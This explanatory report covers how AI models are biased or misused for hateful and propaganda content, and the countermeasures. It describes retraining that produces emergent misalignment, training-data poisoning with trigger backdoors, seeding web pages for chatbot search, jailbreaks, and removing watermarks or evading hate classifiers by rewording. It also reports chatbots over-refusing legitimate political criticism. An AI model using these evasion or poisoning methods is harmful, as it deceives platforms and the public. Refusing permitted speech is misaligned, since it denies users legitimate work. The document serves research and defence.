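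Narrow retraining can also have much wider effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues retrained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. It gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. The model had apparently learned something about the intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

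This wider misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment, is hard to predict. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it varied from question to question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models and 13 sets of training examples, and noted that two models with the same overall rate of bad answers can misbehave in entirely different ways. A company that retrains a model for an unrelated purpose would therefore have to test separately for prejudice.

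One defence is to block the change during retraining. The persona study found a small set of directions in a model's activations shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training. Removing those directions throughout retraining reduced the rate of bad answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. This could protect a company that retrains a model in good faith, but somebody who wants a bigoted model would leave the protection out.

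Other people can still test the finished model if they have access to it. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) proposes a check for models that summarize text. The check measures whether summaries link some groups with harmful or exaggerated traits more than others, and uses clean data to set how large a difference is suspicious. If the original model is public, a tester can also compare its answers with the retrained copy's. Outsiders can't do either check if the copy runs only on its owner's computer.

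### Planting text in the training data

Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, so anyone who publishes online might influence a future model. Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested how much planted text it takes to change a model's behaviour. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

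The models were trained to produce nonsense after a particular trigger phrase and write normally the rest of the time, which is different from learning a prejudice. Planting a prejudice about a large religious or ethnic group would probably take more text, because the group appears in many other documents that may contradict the planted claim, while a made-up trigger appears nowhere else in the data. The researchers also did not test whether the behaviour would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the main result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

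Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, came closer to testing a slant. They first estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would reach a model's training data. Comments appeared on 3.4 per cent of the pages in their sample, 71.9 per cent of test comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those got through the filters:

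0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 planted documents into the data. The researchers simulated all this without posting on real websites.

They then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models came to prefer the favoured company, but ordinary post-training removed about 60 per cent of the effect in the smallest model and more than 85 per cent in the two largest. By contrast, the San Diego team found that post-training left ordinary stereotypes almost unchanged. This may be because those stereotypes appear throughout the training text, while a planted preference depends on a tiny part of it.

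Researchers have also planted social bias, but they put the examples into the training set themselves. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) paired a small number of prompts in African American English with toxic or stereotyped replies, and reported that the dialect alone could then trigger such replies. *Backdooring Bias (B²) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2024) made an image model produce biased pictures only when two particular ordinary words appeared together in a request, so an audit that never used that pair would miss the bias.

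Defenders can remove suspicious text before training, limit its influence during training or test the finished model, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). For example, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) left websites under European Union sanctions out of its training data. Anthropic argues that defenders are somewhat favoured because an attacker has to choose what text to plant before the developer inspects the data and the model.

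But some defences work better against nonsense than against opinions. Developers sometimes use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the less natural kinds of planted text but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs. A planted opinion looks like any other opinion, so it is hard for a filter to detect.

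### Planting pages for chatbots to find

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a propagandist can influence their answers without changing the model. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) concludes that the articles are meant for AI rather than human readers.

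NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested 10 chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 34 per cent of 450 answers and debunked them in 48 per cent. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, six of the ten treated the ban as fact, although he had not banned it.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reported a very different result in April 2025. Its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, several times each and from two countries. Only 5 per cent of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Eight per cent cited Pravda sites, but most of those did not use the site to support the claim. Nearly all the citations were in answers to narrow questions with little reliable coverage, a situation known as a data void. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had used poor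 sources for lack of better ones, and found little evidence of successful manipulation.

The two audits counted different things. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated someone trying to generate misinformation, and NewsGuard counted an answer as a failure even if the chatbot repeated the claim with a caution. The later audit counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Both used very few claims. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 per cent agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. This is much stronger evidence that most users will rarely see such claims.

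Models are still weak on obscure questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media mostly did not. Both models repeated the contested claims in about 70 per cent of their answers, often with a caveat or an attribution. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 per cent of all its answers and Mistral in about 34 per cent. In one test, Mistral stated that Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation.

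Manipulation and a data void can both contribute to a chatbot repeating a false story. A propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event, because reliable outlets rarely report on things that never happened. A chatbot may then use the planted story for lack of better sources.

AI assistants also cite sources owned or influenced by hostile states where there is no data void. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited such sources in 34.6 per cent of Russian-language answers, 9.8 per cent of English ones and 4.0 per cent of Latvian ones. They did so most often on well-documented subjects. The Pravda network supplied only 1 per cent of these citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally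 factual but rarely identified sources as state-owned.

Blocking known propaganda sites may not change a chatbot's answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for 1 of 34 answers, down from 30. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change, though 34 answers are too few to detect a modest effect. NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding new web addresses and that its claims also appear on the sites it copies from. Developers could also have chatbots identify state media and warn users when a claim has no independent source.

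Switching from chatbots to search engines would not solve the problem. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

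### Reach, cost and visibility

| Method | Who can do it | Cost | Who gets slanted answers | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the instructions | The operator or an insider | Almost nothing | Every user of that product | Obvious if crude, hard to see if subtle |
| Retraining a copy | Anyone with an open-weight model and computing power | Low for a small model | Only people who use that copy | Testable if the copy is public |
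| Planting training text | Potentially anyone who publishes online | Uncertain for a prejudice | Potentially users of every product built on the model | Very hard to see |
| Planting web pages | Anyone who publishes online | Low per page, but success may take many pages | Mostly people who ask about the planted subject | Often visible in the cited sources |

Changing a model's instructions is the most dependable way to bias it, and such a change led Grok to show real users openly antisemitic text. Planting training text could reach the most people, but an attacker cannot control whether a developer collects the text or whether its effect survives post-training. Planting web pages for a model's search tool to find can work within days and requires no access to the model, but the pages lose their influence once better sources appear or the search tool drops them.

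A tester can turn off web search to check whether a slant comes from the retrieved pages. If it doesn't go away, the tester can try the same model without the product's system prompt, which some developers allow through an interface for programmers. If the slant remains after both changes, it probably comes from training, and the tester could find out whether somebody planted it only by examining the training data.

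## How can mass-produced biased content be detected and limited?

A hateful cartoon or slanted article passes through several companies' systems before it reaches a reader. The AI developer can refuse the request or mark the output, and the platform can remove the post or close the accounts behind it. Each of these measures misses some material, and some also block harmless speech.

### Refusals and bans at the generator

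Developers can check a request before the model answers it and the output before the user sees it. OpenAI said its video app Sora checked prompts, several frames of each video and a transcript of the sound, according to The Algemeiner's *Antisemitic AI-Generated Videos Flood OpenAI’s New Sora 2 App*.

*Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* describes a test of such safeguards by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. Between August and October 2025, its analysts gave four video generators the same 50 hateful or extremist prompts. OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 30, Google's Veo 3 refused 10, Hedra's Character-3 refused 2 and the older Sora 1 refused none. All four made a video of a visibly Jewish man operating a weather-control machine, an image that alludes to a conspiracy theory but contains no slur or threat.

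The test used only 50 prompts, so Sora 2's true refusal rate for such requests could be anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent, which is still well above Veo 3's. It included no harmless requests, so a generator that refused everything would have ranked first. OpenAI discontinued Sora, the best performer, in March 2026, according to PPC Land (2026).

Products differ just as widely on other subjects. The Tow Center asked six generators for pictures of 15 public figures at a protest. Grok allowed anything, Sora was highly restrictive and ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Another ADL test used more than 25,000 chats to score six chatbots on how well they recognised and countered hateful content. Claude had the highest overall score, 80, and Grok the lowest, 21 (The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*).

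Some newer language models reliably refuse openly hateful requests. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) sent each of nine models 1,836 requests about 34 groups. Half asked for hostile text and half for positive or neutral text. Two-thirds of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safeguards. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and the open-weight GPT-OSS produced no hateful text. Mistral-7B-Instruct, another open-weight model, produced 1,253 hateful answers. It received only 918 hostile requests, so the jailbreaks apparently made some of its answers to harmless requests hateful too.

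Both jailbreaks came from an earlier study, so developers had had time to block them. GPT-5-nano also refused many harmless requests, answering only 315 requests in total although 918 were harmless. It probably rejected almost every request that came inside a jailbreak, harmless or not.

GPT-OSS shows that an open-weight model can have strong safeguards, but anyone can retrain a copy to remove them. People can misuse other open models without retraining them. JTA's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* (2025) reports that ADL researchers found the open-source models they tested easy to manipulate into writing antisemitic text.

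Developers can also ban accounts, which stops a user from rewording a refused request. But a banned user can open a new account or switch to another service, as the people behind the campaign against Japan's prime minister probably did after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages, so one company may see only a small part of a campaign.

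### How a text watermark works

A provenance mark is a hidden signal or signed record showing that AI made or edited a file. For text, the usual mark is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "grey" or "overcast" would fit, and normally a random number determines which word the model picks. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine it. Readers can't see the difference, but anyone with the key can test for the watermark.

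Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. A much simplified version works like this:

1. The model draws two candidates for the next word, using its ordinary probabilities.
2. A formula combines the key, the two preceding words and each candidate, and gives each candidate a 0 or a 1.
3. The model writes the candidate with the 1. If both have the same number, it picks one at random.

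To test a passage, a checker recalculates these numbers and counts the 1s. About half the words in ordinary text get a 1. In watermarked text, two different candidates have a three-in-four chance of including at least one 1, so the expected share is:

share of 1s = 0.75 − 0.25c

Here c is the chance that both candidates are the same word. When only one word is possible, c is 1 and the share is 0.5, the same as in ordinary text. The watermark is therefore weak in factual passages, computer code and text that the model has only proofread.

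Suppose the share of ones in watermarked text averages 61 per cent. A 200-word watermarked passage would contain about 122 ones, compared with about 100 in ordinary text. A checker who flagged every passage with at least 117 ones would catch about 79 per cent of watermarked passages and wrongly flag about 1 per cent of ordinary passages.

If somebody replaces a quarter of the words at random, each word has a 42 per cent chance (0.75³) of keeping its signal, because it and the two words before it must all be unchanged. The expected count falls to about 109, and the checker catches only about 15 per cent of the passages.

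OpenAI's tests of its own watermark produced similar results. With a target of 1 per cent false alarms, its detector caught about 80 per cent of 200-token passages, but only 17 per cent after a quarter of the words had changed, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. To hide the source of propaganda, someone could make such changes with a second AI model that has no watermark.

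Text length also limits watermarking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the experts who drafted the EU's marking code discussed a length threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because watermarking can reduce the quality of very short texts. Most comments and many social media posts are shorter than that, so watermarks are better suited to finding AI-written articles, like those that Iranian operators placed in news outlets, than to finding floods of comments.

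A positive watermark test shows only that the model probably helped to produce the text. An honest news report that Claude translated would test positive too. Each company also has its own key, so a platform would need a separate check for every provider. Because methods like this one add the watermark during sampling, someone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

### Signed records for pictures and other files

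Files can carry a signed provenance record. The most common standard, C2PA, works with pictures, video and other formats. The software that makes a picture calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a private key. A checker recalculates the code and uses a matching public key to confirm the signature. If somebody has altered the picture, the codes no longer match. Forging a valid record would require the private key.

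Removing a record is much easier. It is stored in the file's metadata, not in the image itself, so taking a screenshot, re-saving the file or converting it to another format can remove it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Some companies also hide a watermark in the image, which can survive these changes. Since a mark can be missing for many reasons, its absence is not evidence that a person made the picture.

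Marks help readers only if somebody checks for them. Anyone can read a C2PA record with free software, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) mentions public tools for identifying the company's images and audio. Text is harder to check. Anthropic limits its text detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and its examples do not include social media platforms.

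Platforms have been slow to show marks to users. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with a C2PA record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real footage. The test used a single video and predates the EU's marking rules.

### The EU's marking rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

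Organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that nobody has reviewed or edited, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026). The code offers a voluntary way to meet both duties. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. xAI, Midjourney and Suno, whose tools people have used to make hateful material, were not on the list, but the legal duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

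The labelling duty misses much of this material. The Act defines a deepfake as something that could pass for real, so a demeaning cartoon usually needs no label. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt, which covers many individuals who make bigoted content on their own. A covert propagandist outside Europe is unlikely to obey the rule. The duty on providers matters more because it doesn't depend on the user's honesty, but it deals only with where content came from, not whether it is hateful.

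### Classifiers and the text they get wrong

Platforms use classifiers, models that score each post for hatefulness, to decide which posts to remove or send to a reviewer. Developers mostly trained these classifiers on text written by people. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 7,838 samples written by six language models. The classifiers generally worked, but did worse on text from newer language models.

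Becker's team repeated the test using the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts that a classifier catches with the share of flagged texts that are actually hateful, with 1 being a perfect score. OpenAI's newer moderation model scored 0.94 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.66 on text from GPT-4.

GPT-4's text may not be as much harder to classify as the lower score suggests, because only 30 per cent of its samples were hateful, compared with about 72 per cent of the GPT-3.5 samples. A classifier that caught 90 per cent of hateful texts and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of harmless ones in both sets would score 0.91 on the GPT-3.5 samples and 0.76 on the GPT-4 samples. The different proportions of hateful text could therefore explain about half of the fall in score.

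People can also rewrite hateful text to get past a classifier. In both studies, replacing individual words worked best. Having a model paraphrase the whole text worked less well because the result often lost its hateful meaning or its target. Becker and colleagues read ten paraphrases written to evade Google's Perspective classifier and found that four were no longer hateful and five no longer attacked the same group.

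Classifiers also flag harmless text. In the repeated test, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, including statements by speakers who were glad to be gay. Becker and colleagues blame their chosen cut-off scores, since the problem disappeared when they used the original study's cut-offs. A platform that chose its cut-off for the best overall performance could make the same mistake without noticing.

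Dialect causes similar errors. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of this bias came from the people who labelled the training tweets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect. A filter meant to protect Black users can therefore block their posts more often than other people's, so platforms need to measure false alarms separately for each dialect and group.

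### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the material it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are hateful and made with AI, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other posts. It would correctly flag 900 posts and wrongly flag 9,990.

| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful AI items | 1,000 | 900 |
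| Everything else | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged posts, or 8.3 per cent, are hateful. If the platform automatically removed every flagged post, it would delete about 11 innocent posts for every hateful one. If reviewers spent 30 seconds on each flagged post, they would need about 91 hours. For even half of the flagged posts to be hateful, the platform would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.09 per cent.

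Searching within suspicious accounts helps more than a slightly better detector would. Suppose investigators find a group of such accounts with 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are hateful AI items. The same detector would correctly flag 900 of these and wrongly flag 90 other posts, so 91 per cent of its flags would be correct.

### Finding accounts that work together

Investigators look for signs that one operator controls many accounts, such as accounts that repeatedly post at the same time. If two accounts each post ten times a day at random, they will post in the same minute about twice a month. Two hundred such coincidences in a month would suggest that the same person or program runs both. But people who don't know each other also post at the same time during a football match or after breaking news, so investigators have to compare the accounts with others that were active then.

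Another sign is long phrases that appear on many accounts. Searching for them works well when an operator copies and pastes, but generative AI weakens this method because it can vary the wording of every post. Software can compare the meanings of posts instead, but this produces more false alarms because real supporters of a cause also repeat one another's arguments.

AI doesn't change the infrastructure behind the accounts, so an operator may still use the same internet addresses, devices, payment details or website registrations for all of them. Operators also make mistakes, such as the repeated captions and typing errors that exposed the network using stolen faces in Canada. Outsiders can see the captions, but usually only the platform can see the devices and addresses.

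AI developers have evidence that social media platforms lack, such as the requests users type. In the case of the pro-Russian network Rybar, OpenAI could trace tweets on six accounts to a single request. The tweets shared little wording, so the platform alone might have missed the connection. Developers and platforms can detect more mass-produced content by sharing evidence, but this also discloses information about what users type.

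### What platforms remove and what the law requires

CyberWell recorded how many of the 307 antisemitic AI-generated posts in its sample the platforms eventually removed. The post counts below are calculated from the percentages it published.

| Platform | Posts | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 88.2% |
| Instagram and Facebook | 115 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 28.1% |
| X | 25 | 20% |

X's figure is based on about 5 removals out of 25 posts, so its true rate is uncertain, but the gap between TikTok and YouTube is too large to be chance. The kinds of post also differed between platforms. Overall, the platforms removed 87.3 per cent of the posts that openly called for or celebrated violence. The posts that stayed up mostly relied on jokes, stereotypes or code, such as juice-box emojis for Holocaust victims.

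CyberWell found that platforms often removed violent posts only after they had received hundreds of thousands or even millions of views. CyberWell had reported some of the material to the platforms, so the removal rates it found may be higher than those for posts that no expert group has noticed.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content and to give reasons when they remove a post. All but small companies must also offer an appeal. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to public debate. National laws and other EU rules determine what is illegal. The act doesn't make platforms check every post or remove hateful material that is legal, which may include a stereotyped cartoon.

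Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first such fine, over the platform's verification badges, advertising archive and researchers' access to data, rather than its failure to remove hateful posts. Independent researchers need access to data to find coordinated accounts and to check how well a platform enforces its rules.

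### The free-expression objection

All of these measures can suppress legitimate speech. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found signs of this in chatbots. For its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 per cent of those about countries that permit it. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thai law, although the researchers sent their requests from Australia.

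The requests were for political criticism, so the refusals show that safeguards can block more than they were meant to, and critics of repressive governments may lose the most. The result doesn't show that models should write hateful material. The Board used a small number of prompts and could not tell whether the refusals came from training data, deliberate rules or both. The models' explanations were unreliable. Some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

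The objection is strongest against automatic removal, which would wrongly delete many posts, as in the base-rate example, and against vague rules whose enforcement nobody can appeal. It is weaker against closing a network of fake accounts, because the platform is acting on the deception and the network's operator can still express the same opinion honestly. Platforms can also stop recommending a doubtful post while a person reviews it. This slows the post's spread without deleting it, though the author may never learn that the platform did this.

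### Labels and replies

Labels tell readers that AI made the content without removing it. According to Uuk, University of Cambridge researcher Walter Pasquarelli cites evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. In a 2024 experiment by Altay and Gilardi, people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them. This happened even when the headlines were true or a person had written them, so labels can also harm honest work.

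Labelling AI-generated content is most useful when the harm depends on deception. A label on the fake protest videos that Euronews described would let viewers know that there had been no crowd. Viewers would learn almost nothing from a label on a cartoon that compares Muslims with snakes, because they already know it isn't a photograph. Labelling only some AI content could also make unlabelled AI content look more trustworthy.

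Another option is counter-speech, or answering hateful posts instead of removing them. In a 2021 experiment with 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages, Hangartner and colleagues replied to some users and left the rest alone as a comparison group. Replies that encouraged empathy with the people under attack led users to delete more of their old hateful posts and to write slightly fewer new ones over the next four weeks. Jokes and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect.

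The improvement was small, and it depended on reaching a person who could feel embarrassed or change their mind. An automated account or a paid propagandist would probably ignore the reply. Counter-speech might still help other people who read the exchange, including members of the group under attack, but the experiment measured only the behavior of the people who wrote the hateful posts.
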